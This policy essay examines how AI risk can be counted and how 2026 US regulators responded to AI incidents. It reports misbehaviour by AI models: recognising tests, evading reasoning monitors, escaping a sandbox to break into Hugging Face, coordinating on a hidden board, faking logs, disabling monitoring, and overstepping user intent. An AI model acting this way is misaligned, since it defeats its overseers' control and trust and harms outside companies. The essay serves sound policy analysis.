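OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, a new version of its leading model, showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. That may be because it behaves well in general, and OpenAI found that it took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated office work. But the low cheating rate can't rule out that the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

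The size of the possible error is easy to work out:

test score = share of tests recognised × cheating rate when recognised + share not recognised × cheating rate when not recognised

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never cheats in them, but cheats in 8 percent of the runs it takes for real work. It would cheat in 0.8 percent of test runs and 8 percent of customer runs. These figures are invented, and nothing suggests that they describe GPT-6.2 Astra, but a tester who has only the 0.8 percent figure can't rule them out. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would help a little, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

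Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. An AI model can learn to tell a test from real work without anyone intending it, so proving that a developer had broken the law would be much harder. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine what models do for real customers, and to do that a regulator would need the developer's logs.

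Bad scores are better evidence than good ones because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. A model that cheats in half its runs, even though it may well suspect a test, probably cheats elsewhere too. This isn't certain, since some tests look so much like puzzles that a model may treat tricks as part of the game. A law could reasonably use a bad score as a reason to inspect a model more closely. Letting a good score exempt a model would be riskier, because developers would then want to keep training until the model passed. That training might teach the model to recognise the test, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

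Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. To argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each consideration makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to make it very unlikely. That works only if the considerations don't share a weakness. If models recognise tests, both the alignment assessment and some of the experience with earlier models are less reliable.

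Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They also guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude, so a regulator with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

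### A number for capability

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, officials might do better to measure ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, into one scale. It reflects gains that some other measures don't, such as the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which hardly showed in pretraining loss.

Statisticians commonly build such a scale by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then finding the values that best fit all the known scores:

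expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests. But two models with the same overall ability can differ greatly in specific skills, such as breaking into computer networks.

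In November 2026 an online writer, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposed tying a legal or voluntary duty to this index. By the time a company's models reach 205 points, it would have to devote a quarter of its computing to safety. The quarter comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. For the 205 points, ptd starts with the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time had 169 points. The worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, cost about $700 billion, and ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. The trigger should then be roughly:

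169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ damage from the theft in billions of dollars)

This gives 208 points for a $3 billion theft and 203 for a $6 billion one. The assumption that danger doubles every 5 points matters much more than the size of the theft. For $5 billion in damage, the trigger would be 187 points if danger quadrupled every 5 points and 230 if it grew by half. In a forecasting model that ptd cites, AI surpasses top human experts at about 210 points, so a trigger at 230 would come too late to be much use. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and mainly wants companies to get used to commitments with definite conditions. That seems a fair reason to choose some number, but a weak one for putting this number in a law.

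Companies now want high scores because they attract customers, but if a legal duty began at 205 points, some would prefer to score 204. To stay below the threshold, a developer could train a model to fail certain benchmarks, submit it for testing with too little time to reason, or build a model that was excellent at one dangerous task but mediocre at others. Epoch AI would also face a difficulty, because adding or dropping a benchmark could change which companies the law covered.

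The duty also requires measuring how much computing goes to safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, model and type of work for all their computing, then publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a limit and 20 percent with one. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

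An auditor can count work hours accurately and still disagree with the company about what the work was for. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can perfectly separate safety work from capabilities research. Their rule is deliberately over-inclusive because they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

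### One model, many settings

A model's cheating rate depends on its setting, including the other agents in it. Newsroom America published a report on Harvard-affiliated research in which 94 percent of coding agents broke the rules after seeing another agent's shortcut accepted, compared with 4 percent of agents that had seen only legitimate work.

Tools and permissions then determine how much harm a bad action can do. In simple terms:

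expected harm = tasks × chance of a bad action × chance that safeguards miss it × harm if they do

Suppose a model does 10,000 tasks a day and takes an unauthorised action in one of every 1,000, which comes to ten a day. The amounts in the table are invented.

| What the model can do | Harm per action | Missed by safeguards | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions in a chat window | $10 | All | $100 |
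| Delete a company's files | $5,000 | All | $50,000 |
| Delete files if a person approves | $5,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Change settings on a hospital network if a person approves | $1,000,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 |

The model's training compute, index score and rate of bad actions are the same in every row, but the expected harm in the last row is 10,000 times that in the first. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks it depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in rules that reward careful developers, but his point seems right.

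In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the impact minimal. It immediately suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removed the danger to outside websites from those tests without changing any model.

Permissions are also fairly easy to record. Software settings determine whether an agent can delete files or send e-mail, and an inspector can usually look them up. After the imagined attack on a power grid, a government could order that no AI agent change the grid's controls without a person's approval. The order would need no threshold and would go to electricity companies, which are few and already regulated. It would address the danger more directly than a limit on training compute and be about as easy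 to state.

Officials might still get permissions wrong. An agent that can only read private messages may be safe enough, and so may one that can only post on public websites, but an agent that can do both can leak the messages. And a person who has to approve 500 actions a day will probably stop reading them.

AI companies' internal use of their models also matters. Anthropic's risk report covers internal use separately and describes catastrophic harm through outside use as less likely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the agents working inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A count of customers or released models would not include these agents.

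Regulators could also count failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of tasks that went well is unknown, so the total could rise just because more people use agents. The categories are more informative. Only 6 percent of the reports involved reward hacking, while 43 percent involved agents doing more than the user wanted, so a regulator who tested only for reward hacking could miss most of what users complained about.

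### What the official record leaves out

People affected by an AI system often know things about its use that aren't in any log. Governments can ask them, but in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that officials keep mainly the answers that fit categories they chose beforehand. Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap*, after Scott. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records attendance, meetings and comments on the design, but these records have no place for a demand not to use the system at all.

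Pandey and Saxena compared 22 documents about public technology in three American places. For each passage, they noted whose voice appeared and where, which words described public input and official decisions, and what was missing that residents had said elsewhere. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussing them.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool since 2016 to score families when someone reports possible child abuse. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project, but it mostly consulted staff, service providers, advocacy groups and other professionals. None of the documents lists the scored families as participants or mentions their objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger. Pandey and Saxena also cite a study showing how much the setting affected outcomes. The algorithm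 alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, but workers reduced it to 9 percent by using their own judgement, which Scott would have called métis.

Detroit police bought facial recognition in 2017 without a public hearing. Residents campaigned against it for years, but the city council extended the contract in 2020 after hearing their objections. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define for themselves. A similar exception in an AI law could remove public input during an emergency, when officials are most likely to overlook something.

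Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering an independent commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions: a legal power to refuse that existed before any dispute, a body outside the police, a burden of proof on the city, and yearly reviews. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

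The evidence is strongest for Allegheny, where an important objection is missing from the record. The evidence for Detroit is less convincing. The source for the council debate is a radio station's report, which quotes the campaigner Tawana Petty's objection directly. The council seems to have heard the demand and rejected it, which may have been wrong but isn't the same as filtering it out. Documents also can't show what officials understood or why they decided as they did. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for their differences, and all three come from American cities or counties with organised opposition, so the study can't show how common the trap is. They say that a consultation that produced real accountability without any outside legal power behind it would prove them wrong, but they found none in the research they reviewed.

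An emergency order on AI could repeat Allegheny's mistake with a simple form. If hospitals had to report incidents by model, date and type of malfunction, a nurse who thought the hospital shouldn't use an agent for that job at all would have nowhere to say so. A blank box for other concerns would be easy to add, but someone would have to read the answers.

### Who can do the counting

The table sorts the properties by what it takes to measure them.

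| Countable now, from outside | Countable with access to the company | Matters of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centres, roughly | Training compute, and chip-hours by project | Which projects count as safety work |
| Cheating rate of a released model on a fixed test | Cheating in logs of real use | Whether a model would behave the same way if it suspected no test |
| Capability index score of a released model | The same score for an unreleased model | Which abilities are dangerous enough to restrict |
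| Incidents that users report in public | Agents' permissions and blocked actions | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Public hearings held | Complaints to the company or its customers | Whether to use the system at all |

Some parts of alignment and deployment context are therefore measurable, as chips are, and many more would be if a government could see a company's records. In an emergency, permissions are probably the quickest of these to check. Logs of real use would take longer because someone has to find the bad actions in them.

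Even with access to a company's private data, reviewers can't reduce the third column to a count. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

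## What US authorities relied on after the AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by name, in an order that contained no measure of compute or risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's servers. California law already included a compute threshold, but state officials decided that OpenAI had not been required to report the break-in. Both episodes test the three predictions that governments under pressure rely on counts, on existing legal categories, or on official discretion.

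### Ten days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles much of America's electronic spying, would then decide how well a model had to score to be a "covered frontier model". The definition didn't mention computing operations, chips or users, so nobody could say which models it covered until the director set the required score.

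The scheme was also voluntary. Developers could ask whether a model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order expressly ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different law to impose a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. In a letter of 12 June, he told Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without the department's permission, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no way to block only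 foreigners at short notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter beyond the laws he cited. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken concerns to the White House. Officials believed that someone had found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. According to Mayer Brown, the jailbreak reportedly let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The administration complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that models already on the market carried the same risks, and that one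 narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that he withdrew all the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

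### Citizenship as a proxy

Training compute played no part in these decisions, and the letters set no compute threshold for who had to comply. Lutnick chose the models by name, which matches prediction (c). The old legal category of "foreign person" in the export rules determined who could use them, which fits prediction (b).

Citizenship served as a proxy for the risk that a hostile government would get the models' abilities. It was far too broad, covering a Canadian paralegal and the security staff of allied governments using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. It was also too narrow, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The approved list of 26 June was a better proxy for safe use, but the published parts of the letter don't explain how an organisation got on it.

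Lutnick had to stretch the old category of exports a long way to cover access to an AI model. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a model is an export. A user types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and a bill before Congress would have given the department the power to control such access.

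The government's best argument is probably distillation. A foreign laboratory with access to a model could train its own model on the answers and eventually get much of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Customers receive a program as object code, which a determined engineer can sometimes work back into the source code, but the export rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as an export.

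A compute threshold was already available. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations on the export control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Officials in a hurry in June 2026 could have revived this recent number and didn't, which makes their response a fairly good test of whether emergency regulation relies on measurable proxies. The test is imperfect because they also had political reasons to avoid a measure they had recently thrown out.

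Critics mostly objected that the order was improvised. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called it "baffling" when the same government was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it politicised AI and concentrated control over it, though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting sweeping controls. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, asked about what its signatories saw as a significant new use of export powers. The head of the responsible Commerce bureau later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not required it (S&P Global, 2026).

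The test of discretion was whether two officials working separately would reach the same decision. No second official was asked to decide. If Anthropic was right that rival models carried the same risks, another official might well have named those models too, or named none.

Naming specific models still had advantages over setting a compute threshold. An order covering everything above 10²⁶ operations could have shut down competitors' models that had no reported jailbreak. Lutnick's order took effect the day he sent it, and he could reverse it just as quickly. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt the order's legal basis but accept that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual support. They suggest that Commerce could later publish the technical features that concern it, so that other developers would know whether their models raised the same concerns.

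The June letters also fit poorly with the conclusion that emergency rules will neglect the setting in which people use a model, since the letters were entirely about who could use the models. Officials first addressed that setting very crudely, through citizenship, and then somewhat less crudely two weeks later.

The NSA's test, by contrast, might one day measure something close to the danger itself. But Porter's engineers adopted standard calculations so that sceptical outsiders could check them, and outsiders can't check a classified score. There is a good reason to keep the test secret, since publishing it would help developers train for it and might help attackers too. But a company on the wrong side of the line would have to take the director's word for it.

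### What SB 53 counts

California's frontier model law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

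All frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. The large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they find in their internal use of models. Only the large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation. The numbers determine who has duties, but they do little to define a good safety plan. As the California Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

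A second set of numbers defines a "catastrophic risk", which has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The incident also has to involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user.

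Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular site where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it said that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July OpenAI said that the intruder was its own AI.

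OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safety filters switched off for an accurate result. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to the company's account in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and got in using stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

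METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the findings of their investigation in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where they left notes for each other, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators could examine only 18 days and had agreed with OpenAI not to assess how effective its safeguards were.

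### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law has several thresholds, and he could have meant the one for computing power or the one for harm. The office's spokesperson didn't name a clause either, but added that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which suggests Snow meant the harm threshold.

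The text of the law narrows it down. It lists four kinds of incident, and three of them plainly didn't happen.

| What a developer has to report | The break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Nothing reported near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
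| A developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind has an exception for a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exception applies only to the clause on deception, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not faked logs. The state could still have decided that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, which the law leaves to judgement. Snow also gave his answer before METR's report made the faked logs public.

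The compute threshold could also have kept incidents from being reportable. The duty to report covers only incidents involving a frontier model, which must be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that threshold yet. Outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish these figures, and Anthropic's disclosure in December showed that a very capable model can be below the threshold. But the definition of harm excluded three of the four kinds of incident regardless of compute. A lower compute threshold would not by itself have forced OpenAI to report anything.

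Even California's officials don't entirely agree on whether the attack met the threshold. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls this "unclear." Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that held the August hearing.

Scott's weak claim applies here, unexpectedly. Deaths and dollars are easy to count, and legislators used them to describe harm, just as the foresters used saleable wood to describe a tree. A loss of control that hurt nobody would hardly show up in those measures, although it was the kind of warning the state wanted. The emergency office must begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in January 2027, and the first may well omit the best-known AI incident of 2026.

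SB 53 requires a yearly review only of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Reviewers must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. Those are good reasons to prefer a count, such as training compute. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of an incident, so reviewers could keep the compute threshold up to date without ever examining the clause that failed here.

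Governor Gavin Newsom had made a similar criticism of compute thresholds. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047 because a law that covered only the most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, a less strict bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, though he is judging his own bill. It would also eventually have required yearly outside audits, which would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look.

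### Suing first

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure, and didn't need a new definition to do so. He argues that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance and that OpenAI misled people about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices in question.

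Public nuisance is a very old and flexible legal category with no numerical threshold. The suit is the clearest example of prediction (b) in either episode. It also lets the state raise conduct that SB 53's definition handles badly. For example, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. It has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-outs. A rule that applied to every developer would be harder to attack on that ground.

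OpenAI had already asked the state for such a rule in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to have developers watch for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would be much better than waiting for 50 casualties. But the proposal closely fits the incident OpenAI had just had, and it might not cover an agent that wrecked another company's website without reading anything private.

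Newsom's administration published its own recommendations on 18 November, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use. Companies would need a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order them to use it in an emergency. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to design more capable AI without human input. These proposals rely more on human inspection than on a threshold, except perhaps for the cap.

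### AB 1 lowers the line

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. It would turn much of the November report into law but change the thresholds. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the compute threshold would fall from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. The strictest duties would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This spending test would replace the $500 million revenue test.

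Spending is probably a better measure than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The $100 million limit would also cover smaller companies than the $1 billion limit that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested for regulating companies by their size.

The remaining measures rely little on the compute threshold. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the large developers. Companies would assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, a requirement that would have covered a model like the unreleased one in the July attack. The definition of an incident would expand to cover the summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The emergency office could issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about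 it.

This resembles the approach that defenders of thresholds recommend, which uses a number as a first filter to select companies and then has inspectors look at what those companies are doing. How well it works would depend on whether the evaluators have enough access and expertise to notice faked logs. A developer below 10²⁵ operations would have no evaluator and no duty to report, so the emergency office would need another way to learn about it.

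### SB 27 and the share of computing

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would use a count more ambitiously, to cap the share of computing that large developers devote to recursive self-improvement. Becker introduced it on the same day, and Bonta sponsors it too. Developers would report each month how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter.

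Becker thinks AI is moving too fast for safety checks and that competition makes this worse. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, said companies know the danger but can't slow down alone. A cap that applied to every company would at least remove that excuse. Mowshowitz supports the bill, although a year earlier he would not have endorsed one like it because he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks that risk is worth taking, since self-improving AI could be less than a year away.

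Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, likes AB 1 and some of SB 27 but is worried about using a fraction of computing as the measure. The arithmetic gives some grounds for that:

research compute = cap × total compute

A 20 percent cap would let a company with a million chips use 200,000 of them for the restricted research. If the company's total computing grew 2.6-fold in a year, roughly the recent rate for AI computing as a whole, the same cap would allow 520,000. To hold research at 200,000 chips, the emergency office would have to cut the cap to about 7.7 percent by the end of the year. Quarterly adjustments make this possible, but officials would have to keep lowering the cap while companies lobbied them to leave it alone.

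A cap set as a share of a company's chips also favours companies with many customers. Under the same cap, a laboratory with 200,000 chips could put only 40,000 into this research, even if it was more careful than the company with a million. Serving customers pays for itself, so the cap would give the largest companies a reason to grow their sales and then do more research. Companies are unlikely to cheat by running useless computations, because each extra research chip would require four more doing something else. Auditors would also face the familiar problem of deciding which projects count as safety work.

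An absolute limit measured in chips would avoid the first two problems, but it would stay the same regardless of how many customers a company had, and legislators would have to guess how much research was safe. Mowshowitz describes other tools in the bill that don't depend on the share, including a delay before companies may use new models for AI research and possible limits on how fast capabilities advance. The delay is much easier to check because an inspector needs only two dates and a record of who used the model, although a company might argue about when a revised model became a new one.

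The cap also depends partly on official discretion. Auditors could measure a company's share quite accurately, but the emergency office would choose the permitted share and could change it four times a year. The cap applies by rank, to "the five fastest-moving", so the sixth company would escape it however dangerous its work was, and there would still be a top five if every laboratory slowed down.

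### The fight over 10²⁵ in Washington

The federal debate over numerical thresholds began when Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. The draft treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote the next day that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

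On 30 November, Sacks again argued that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations was too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared it with leading models, which are at around 10²⁷, about 100 times higher. He thinks large companies could easily afford to comply but smaller rivals could not.

He is right that a startup could reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size needs about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above that threshold by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. This growth supports his "eventually", but not his "most of Silicon Valley".

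The factor of 100 is less convincing, because it compares training compute rather than ability. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 can do what took about 9 × 10²⁵ two years earlier, which is more than twice the training compute of the largest model released in 2024. McCandlish also disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold near the top of the range would probably miss much of what Sacks would call the frontier.

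Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered the general charge in August, before the draft leaked. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that many rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or spending. Such an exemption could settle most of this dispute. AB 1 has the same compute threshold, but a startup with a $14 million training run and a small research budget would still be exempt from its strictest duties, though Sacks's objection would still apply to the basic ones.

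Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, but their objections had little to do with its compute threshold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects them to compete by offering the easiest inspection at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, which covers the state laws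 it would override, because the wording was "not precise enough".

The draft shows that the definition of harm can matter much more than the compute threshold. Under these rules, Lutnick could not have shut down Fable 5 with a letter. He would have needed evidence that the jailbreak was about to cause a disaster. This requirement would have protected Anthropic from an order it thought unjustified, but it would also make it hard to stop a model after a warning like the one at Hugging Face, where the loss of control was serious but the damage was small.

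### Where the numbers were

| Response | What it counted or listed | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Scores on a classified test | The pass mark |
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Two named models and users' citizenship | Why those two |
| Commerce letter, 26 June | Approved organisations | Who belonged on the list |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue, 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage | What a good safety plan is, and when deception is serious |
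| Lawsuit, 16 November | Nothing | Whether OpenAI is a public nuisance |
| AB 1 (proposed) | 10²⁵ operations, $100 million in spending, hours to report | What evaluators find, and when to issue emergency orders |
| SB 27 (proposed) | Share of computing | The size of the cap, and what counts as self-improvement |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | 10²⁵ operations, 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage | Whether a disaster is imminent |

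Only the two Commerce letters in the table meet the definition of emergency regulation, and neither contains a threshold. The lawsuit doesn't meet it because it is only an attempt to get a binding order, and the executive order doesn't because its testing scheme was voluntary. Compute thresholds appear in a law that California passed before the incidents and in proposals made months afterward. This is the opposite of prediction (a), that regulators acting in haste would rely on such thresholds.

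The order of events looks like Porter's account of the Army Corps of Engineers, in which the Corps used discretion first and adopted standard numbers after outsiders complained. In 2026, though, a cabinet secretary used discretion to name a company, while state legislators and a private company wrote the thresholds. The legislators might have used numbers however much time they had. The US Constitution forbids them to single out a person or company for punishment, and they have to describe whom a law covers in general terms, which an executive who can write to one company doesn't need to do.

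Two episodes in one country aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the June order may have been due in large part to the administration's poor relations with Anthropic. The episodes do suggest examining the injury thresholds in reporting rules after the next incident. Most of the argument about numbers in 2026 concerned compute thresholds, but California probably didn't get a report because of a clause based on the number of people injured.

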